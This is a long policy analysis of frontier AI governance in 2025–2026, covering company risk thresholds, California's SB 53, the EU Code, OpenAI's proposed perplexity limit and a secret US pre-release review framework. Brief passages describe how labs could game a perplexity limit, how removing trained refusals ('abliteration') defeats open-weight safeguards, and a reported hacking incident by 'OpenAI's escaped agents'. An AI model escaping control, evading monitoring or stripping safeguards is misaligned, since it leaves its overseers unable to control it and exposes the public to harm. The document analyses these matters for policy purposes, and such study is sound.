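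OpenAI then had to write a framework that complied with California's law and the EU Code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopted figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Yet the middle tier for biological and chemical threats repeats the novice threshold of April 2025 almost word for word, and the top tier repeats the older "critical" threshold. The law's much lower bar for a catastrophe did not visibly change the level of ability at which OpenAI considers a model dangerous. The law allowed OpenAI to make that decision, and there may be a good reason for it, since a novice who could make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000.

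The Code pushed OpenAI to cover a risk it had stopped tracking. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed persuasion as one of four main risks, but the 2025 revision left persuasion out of the three risks the company tracked most closely. The newer compliance framework includes "harmful manipulation", a category in the Code, though OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and prefers to address it by monitoring models after release.

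### Who sets the threshold under these laws

A law could set a threshold directly, for example by requiring extra protection for any model that enables 35 percent of novices to complete a certain laboratory task. The same threshold would apply to every company, and a court could compare it with a test result.

SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and then to comply with that framework. Suppose one company sets a threshold of 50 percent, another sets 25 percent, and both companies' models score 30 percent. The first company can legally release its model without extra protection, but the second would break the law by doing the same. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than a lenient one, which gives both a reason to write high or vague thresholds.

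*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with thirteen writers, defends this kind of law on the grounds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that a number written into a statute could soon be out of date. California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which officials can check. The report calls SB 53 a first step and credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Its contributors' later jobs illustrate how small this field is. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that handles emergencies, and one adviser to OpenAI.

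The EU Code is somewhat more demanding. Signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a higher one, so a threshold just above a company's latest model may simply reflect this requirement.

The classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 is the main American case in which an official, the NSA's director, makes the decision instead.

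There is some independent evidence that at least one company set its early thresholds too leniently. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with government guidance and concluded that the policy's thresholds probably allowed more risk than the institute's range for the maximum appropriate for society, which ran from 0.01 percent a year down to a millionth of that figure.

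IAPS also criticized Anthropic for sometimes defining risk in relative terms. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack without AI is 1 in 1,000 a year. A rule that allows AI to add as much risk as that baseline would let the total rise to about 2 in 1,000. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 on the added risk would be ten times stricter. This criticism comes from a single think tank and concerns early, partly tentative thresholds.

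### Lobbying over the laws and the Code

SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, is the clearest documented case of a lab changing the text of a frontier AI bill. In July 2024, Anthropic sent the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, a list of requested changes. In August, Wiener limited the state's power to penalize companies before any harm occurred and dropped plans for a new oversight agency, saying he had addressed core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

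The labs disagreed again over the next bill, SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, OpenAI's voluntary agreement with CAISI could have replaced a legal duty. The law Newsom signed has a narrower provision that lets state officials accept some federal rules on reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pointed out that leading labs already followed many of the practices it required. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' interviews expected large companies to want such a law, but a company would also support one if it thought its practices were good.

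In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in 2025 that the drafters of the Code had held separate workshops for model developers and given other participants less access. In New York, the political committee Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored RAISE. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

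Most of this lobbying was about penalties, enforcement and overlapping rules. No lab in these episodes asked officials to raise the threshold for biological help or to redefine a novice. The labs usually sought lighter obligations, which fits what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture better than an attempt to keep rivals out. They also lost some of these disputes, and the final harm figures are far lower than their own.

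### How companies have moved their own thresholds

These laws rely on company frameworks, so a company can change what the law requires of it by rewriting its framework. OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change makes a threshold stricter.

Several of OpenAI's 2025 changes loosened its framework. Under the 2023 version, a model that could help anyone at all create a known biological threat would have reached the critical level, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the risk. The 2025 version dropped that clause, so such a model may now count only as high. Helping experts develop a less dangerous novel threat no longer puts a model at the high level, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research.

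The new baseline made the threshold stricter. Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 25 percent can do it with everything available today, and 30 percent can do it with a new model. The model adds 5 percentage points over today's tools, but 20 over those of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Without a fixed baseline, each new model would be compared with the chatbots already available and would look less dangerous as those improved.

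OpenAI also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under the 2023 rules, it could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Since 2025, it can release a high-capability model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules take safeguards into account, but the newer one relies more on OpenAI's judgment of whether they are good enough. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements, subject to several conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had closed a similar loophole in 2023.

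The timing of the revision is somewhat suspicious, because OpenAI had recently described its deep research model as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But OpenAI kept the novice threshold, and it was also sensible to work out what to do next as its models approached it.

Both companies have since applied their novice thresholds cautiously. Anthropic introduced its level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July, and it confirms in its compliance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. Hong and colleagues' trial that summer found that the AI models of the time did not significantly help novices. The companies seem to have acted before the laboratory evidence required it, which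 is hard to reconcile with the idea that they interpret thresholds only to their own advantage.

The harder decisions now concern the next threshold up. In 2025 Anthropic defined it as substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", such as help designing novel weapons. By 2026 the company's higher threshold concerned novel chemical or biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

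In both cases Anthropic wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it. In February 2026 it had also dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, so a model that crossed the higher threshold would no longer automatically trigger the response the company had promised in 2023.

### A proposal to limit models by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, based on a model's general ability rather than a particular danger. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Labs would agree on limits and promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor what models do.

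Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Suppose a passage has two words left, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is the average probability per word. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

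Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss because it measures what a model learned in the first stage of training, when it is trained to predict large amounts of text. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's own figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

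Those small differences matter because loss is now falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first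 limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

Without a number for the limit, nobody can tell whether the plan would favor OpenAI. A limit just below its best unreleased model would hurt OpenAI badly, while one it had already passed could stop its rivals from advancing. Publishing the scores did give competitors useful information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Altman suggesting that perplexity could help labs establish the safety standards they promised under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the administration. If officials took up the suggestion, a measure that one lab had proposed and calculated on its own data would become part of a national standard.

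Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but considered loss an inadequate basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing well. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability; GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point by comparing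 GPT-4o with o3.

Kaplan also thinks a lab could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. He expects a limit on the first stage of training to push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model's behavior diverge from what people want. Anthropic has found evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

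Kaplan works for a competitor, but his main objection rests on the record of OpenAI's own models, and Pachocki had acknowledged the same limitation, so the objection does not depend on trusting Anthropic. The size of the problem is uncertain. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. He is not sure that closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

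A shared limit also faces practical obstacles. OpenAI measured its scores on private code that other labs do not have, and companies divide text into pieces in different ways, which changes the result. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a common set of texts. They are more worried about cheating. A model trained never to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any word containing it. An auditor would catch such a crude trick, but might need to inspect a company's training methods and data to find a subtler one.

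Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, preferably with restrictions on new training methods. Without those restrictions, labs could store up improvements and make a sudden leap once the limit was lifted. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

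## The unpublished US framework of 2026 and who shaped it

In the summer of 2026, the White House wrote rules for reviewing the most capable American AI models before release, and three of the companies whose models it would review commented on a draft. This is the clearest known case of companies helping to write the rules for reviewing their own models.

The framework concerns cyber capability, a model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Executive Order 14409, which started the process, does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so the case offers no direct evidence about who sets those thresholds. It shows which companies this administration consults and what it gives them. Some of the same officials now help run CAISI, which carries out unclassified biological and chemical tests. The NSA has its own hackers and can build a cyber benchmark without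 a lab's help. CAISI has much less expertise of its own in biology, so labs that had little say over the cyber threshold might have more over a biological one.

### What the order provides for

The White House issued the order on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave officials until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring cyber ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. That list does not include developers or NIST, CAISI's parent agency, though NIST has a consulting role in the wider work. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab has no guarantee of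 learning how close its model came to the threshold.

Officials also had to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers", which could mean writing the rules jointly with the companies or writing rules for dealing with them. Either way, the order gives developers a part in running the system. They can ask whether a model still in development is covered, lend a covered model to the government, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

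The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the two dates may differ. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. Officials would then have the model for two months before the public release, with the banks also using it in the second month.

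The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if a major developer refuses to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. According to a comparison of the two texts by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order cut this to 30 days, closer to the 14 that some industry officials had pushed for.

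This is the best evidence in the episode that industry pressure changed a rule. But BGR does not name the companies that asked for 14 days or show that their request led to the new number. Sacks may have had more influence, or officials may have had doubts of their own. Not all the labs wanted lighter oversight. Amodei called for mandatory outside testing about a week after Trump signed the order.

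Whether the public lost anything depends on how long a good test takes. By UK AISI's timings, a 14-day review would have left little time for anything but automated tests. Thirty days allows some expert work, and 90 would probably have let testers retest the model after the developer fixed any problems. But a longer review also delays the hospitals and utilities that could use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Thirty days may be a sensible compromise, but the administration has not published its reasons for choosing it.

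Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order was much the same as the drafts. BGR is a lobbying firm and may have reason to play down the industry's gains, but the text supports him on the most important point, since the government kept the power to decide which models are covered. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the consultations, above the director of NIST. That strengthened a political appointee's position, and no company is known to have asked for it.

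### Who saw the framework and when

The published accounts give this sequence:

- **Early July.** The government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies, including benchmarks, timelines and rules on access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.
- **Late July.** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).
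- **31 July.** This is the date on the government's text, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **3 August.** A White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the same three labs had given feedback on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.
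- **4 August.** White House staff went over the framework with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Just before the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details.

Semafor was probably describing a different document from the one Axios and Politico described, which would explain why its report seems to contradict theirs. A lab that had edited a draft in late July could truthfully say on 4 August that it had not seen the finished version. Alternatively, Semafor's sources may not have known about their colleagues' edits. There is no conflict over Meta, because neither Axios nor Politico listed it among the companies that saw the draft. The three labs very probably did comment, since two outlets reported their feedback.

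It is less certain that the text was final by the meeting. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the companies were reviewing the "current draft", which would have given them another chance to ask for changes. The date on the document supports the official's claim that it was complete, but officials could have revised it later.

The changes the labs asked for are unknown. An edit might require the government to encrypt a model's files, which would protect everyone from theft, or it might remove a whole class of models from review.

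The labs may have influenced the framework more through earlier deals than through edits. Semafor's sources expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's release, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning without direct proof. Officials also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners before lifting their restrictions. Both companies were in a weak position. The Commerce Department had just given Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that led it to suspend its best models, and OpenAI could see that the same might happen to it.

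### What it reportedly contains

Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the parameters private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and present national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

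These terms leave officials a lot of discretion. "State-of-the-art" could mean only the best model at hacking or the best ten. A "national security risk" might include help with biological weapons, even though the order's benchmark covers only cyber ability. A company that wants to know whether the terms apply to its model has to ask officials, which is easier if it already talks to the White House.

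The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exemption for open-weight models seems to have been added between June and August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* adds that Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Huang is a prominent supporter of open models. The timing suggests that he may have influenced the exemption, but neither report shows that he asked for it or that earlier drafts lacked it. If he won the exemption, the influence came from a chip maker rather than the labs that commented on the draft.

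Another reported rule would limit access to a model by "employees" during the 30-day review, and would require the model to be stored in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. A lab would be unlikely to propose the rule under that reading, because losing the use of its best model for a month would seriously harm it. But "employees" could also mean government staff. The order calls for protection against "insider risk" and theft of intellectual property when officials have access to a model, and limits on government staff would benefit the labs. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which side the rule favors.

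Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. That makes the test more accurate, but testers learn little about models a lab uses only internally. Nolan points out that an unreleased model took part in the hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it. Labs have an interest in keeping early versions to themselves, but no report says who proposed testing models close to release. According to Nolan, this was already roughly the practice in July.

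Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. In August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Weeks later, the White House asked labs not to share new models with UK AISI.

### Objections to the secrecy

Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Semafor noted that companies not briefed by officials faced the prospect of deciding whether to join a framework they had not read.

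Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules for AI, wrote on X, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In September, ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led 28 organizations in asking Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies might "enable regulatory capture", but gave no evidence that capture had already happened. They accepted that officials may need to withhold some passages for security reasons.

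The signatories range from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and their concerns differ. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, worries mainly about government power. He called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes it as a de facto licensing system.

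Representative Lori Trahan objected to the agencies in charge. She said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency", where people can see and question it. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing frontier AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. This arrangement is close to the opposite of company control, but it could also lead to bad decisions. If the agency accidentally set its threshold too high, the labs would benefit as much as if they had asked it to.

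A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to TechRadar, the administration has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret for national security. National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train on published hacking tasks and attackers could learn which skills worry the government most. The argument is weaker for hiding the procedure, such as how a company applies for review or what qualifies a trusted partner.

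### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the rules for access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies should not test them in secret.

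The White House science office soon released 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

In September the two sides reached an agreement about producing records, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying list:

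| Records | Pages | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations, legal advice |
| 28 messages to labs naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

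Some of these grounds are hard to reconcile with what officials had said and done. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a few classified passages, though they claimed in the letter that they could not reasonably separate out anything for release. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly with a text that officials had reviewed with several companies. No court seems to have ruled on these claims by early November.

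The 28 messages provide a rare detail about how trusted partners are chosen. According to the government, the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the cyber director's office. Officials therefore seem to choose from the labs' own customers, which gives the labs real influence over who gets early access. Officials still have to approve each partner. They were doing so by 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, which supports the view that the framework partly recorded an existing practice.

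The framework was still secret when CBS News checked on 10 September and after companies signed the White House Accord later that month. The administration refused Protect Democracy's request for it in October, and nothing suggests that it has published the framework since.

### White House control over CAISI

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

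The halt looks more like the result of a struggle within the government than a favor to the labs. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI days earlier.

Still, labs can benefit from a halt in publication they did not ask for, because a public report of a dangerous weakness is embarrassing. CAISI did publish an item on a Chinese model in August, so the halt may have applied mainly to American models. Officials might have done this to protect American companies or to keep foreign governments from learning what they knew about American models.

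According to Reuters, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for the October plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, which put another security official in charge of coordinating AI policy.

The Associated Press's November account of CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office came from two former officials who asked not to be named, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. But the October account came from someone inside the White House and describes much the same change, so it is reasonable to believe that the White House now has closer control over CAISI.

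An informal arrangement is harder for Congress or the public to check, because no published rule says who may delay or rewrite a finding. The report in ABC News contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes its data. Neither the October nor the November report describes a case in which the White House changed a CAISI result. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision to block Anthropic's models in June.

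### Political control and capture

Political control differs from capture because elected leaders and their appointees, not an industry, steer the agency. But a White House that closely controls CAISI could use it to protect a lab as well as punish one.

Decisions on which the government and the labs disagreed are more informative about who shaped the framework. The administration did not accept a 14-day review. It left the threshold to the NSA, blocked two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. These actions are hard to explain if the labs were in charge. But companies got a much shorter review than the May draft allowed, and three labs got a chance to edit rules that almost nobody else could read.

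One of those three was Anthropic, which the administration had labeled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Officials were in open conflict with the company, so they probably consulted it because they needed access to its models rather than to please it. As the critics argue, such dependence still gives a lab influence, but Anthropic could also lose its products at ninety minutes' notice.

Protect Democracy is also concerned about favoritism. Officials who apply secret rules can reward companies that please them and punish those that don't, which gives companies a reason to compete for favor. This could harm the public as much as capture would, but officials would hold most of the power.

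The strongest evidence for or against capture would come from comparing the late-July draft, including the labs' edits, with the final text. The critics' case would be much stronger if officials accepted changes that weakened the review without a good technical reason, and weaker if they accepted only protections against theft and leaks. Protect Democracy has narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms of a related program for sharing software vulnerabilities, so the labs' edits may stay secret even if it wins in court.

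## Do the standards fit the leading companies better than other developers?

Some current standards suit the leading labs better than they suit developers of open-weight models, so the critics' third premise is partly true. The evidence is weaker for small developers, because the main laws exempt most of them, and for makers of specialized biological models, because they face too little testing. The fourth premise, that the labs' influence produced this fit and left the public worse off, has less support. Independent experts would plausibly have chosen several of the same rules, and California largely refused when OpenAI openly asked for a rule that suited the company.

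### Three measures of fit

A standard can fit a leading lab in three ways that an outsider can check:

- The lab already does what the standard requires, and did so before officials wrote it.
- Compliance takes a smaller share of the lab's revenue than of a competitor's.
- The standard assumes the kind of product the lab sells.

CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's governance framework sets out protocols for reducing risk as California's AI act, SB 53, defines them. This is evidence that OpenAI complies with the law, but not that the law copied OpenAI, because OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy it. The labs' earlier documents are better evidence that the law drew on existing practice. SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both been publishing frameworks since 2023. A newcomer would have to write one, which is fairly cheap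 with METR's free template, but the testing that a serious framework commits a company to is expensive.

### Open-weight developers

A closed lab runs its model on its own computers, so every request passes through systems it controls. It can filter questions and answers, notice that one account has asked about the same pathogen forty times in a week, and close that account. If someone finds a way around a filter, the lab can fix the filter for every user at once.

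The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this with downloaded copies. The only safeguards in those copies are the refusals the developer trained into the model. Anyone with a copy can remove them by training the model further or by editing the parameters that produce refusals, a method called abliteration.

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model can each answer 60 of 100 dangerous questions. Refusals and filters cut the closed model's score to 3. Refusals cut the open model's score to 20, but the score returns to 60 once someone removes them. A standard that judges models with their safeguards in place would probably pass the closed model and fail the open one. OpenAI's framework has such a rule for high-capability models. An open-weight developer that adopted the same rule would have far fewer ways to satisfy it.

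The rule suits closed labs, but it also reflects a real difference in risk. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute found that it did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The institute warns that today's most advanced cyber abilities might become available without the same safeguards. A closed lab can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

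Independent experts would therefore almost certainly give removable safeguards less credit. They might also give closed labs less credit than the labs would like, since British testers got hacking tips out of an OpenAI chatbot in only about six hours. They would have to weigh the benefits of openness too. Even a Just Security article that is highly critical of Chinese models acknowledges that people can inspect and adapt open weights and run them entirely on American hardware.

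CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how a government tester handles the difference. For its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser engine. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

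CAISI compared complete services with bare models. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add filters, and CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have produced different results. But the test was lenient toward the open models because CAISI left their built-in refusals in place. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the open models.

Two of the leading labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have released both open-weight and closed models. The unpublished federal framework reportedly exempts open models altogether.

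### Small developers

Suppose a proper testing program costs $5 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10 percent. OpenAI (2025) made this argument itself in a post about state regulation: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

California's SB 53 avoids most of the problem. It reserves its main duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The start-up would not have to run the $5 million program. A company just above that threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, 20 times the largest lab's share. If the law protects the leading labs from competition, it is mainly from mid-sized rivals.

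Thresholds for computing power exempt still more developers. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated the training computation of many models and given each model a score for overall ability:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Ability score |
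|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

All three Chinese models fall below both thresholds, although they score far higher than GPT-4, which used several times as much computation. Even GPT-5 would be under California's threshold if Epoch's estimate is right.

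Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that computing thresholds favor large firms. Developers that cross one must report to officials, maintain secure facilities and work with evaluators, which smaller labs and public-interest researchers often cannot afford. They also think that rules about computing infrastructure give the companies that own it more say over which risks officials take seriously. Their argument about cost applies only to developers that cross a threshold, and efficient training now lets a company build a very capable model while staying below it.

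The exemptions create a different problem, because a company with little revenue can still make a powerful model. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, though it has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Yet investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, and CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

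Independent experts would probably exempt small companies from the paperwork, as California did. They would be less likely to exempt a highly capable model just because its developer earned little or trained it cheaply. The existing thresholds exempt some of the leading labs' most serious competitors, so they are hard to explain as an attempt by those labs to keep rivals out.

Start-ups may face a disadvantage that does not come from legal requirements. The five companies that have announced testing agreements with CAISI are all large. They get free advice from government specialists and can point to their agreements to reassure cautious customers. A start-up without an agreement gets neither benefit, although CAISI, with perhaps 30 staff, could hardly test every developer.

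### Makers of specialized biological models

Researchers train some AI models on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. These models predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules with a chosen property. Scientists use them to look for drugs and enzymes, but someone could also use them to make a toxin or a virus more dangerous.

Tests for chatbots mostly miss this danger. For example, CAISI tests biology safeguards by asking a model sensitive questions and scoring whether it complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that produces only protein sequences cannot take such a test because it does not converse with users, so it can neither answer the questions nor refuse a dangerous request in words.

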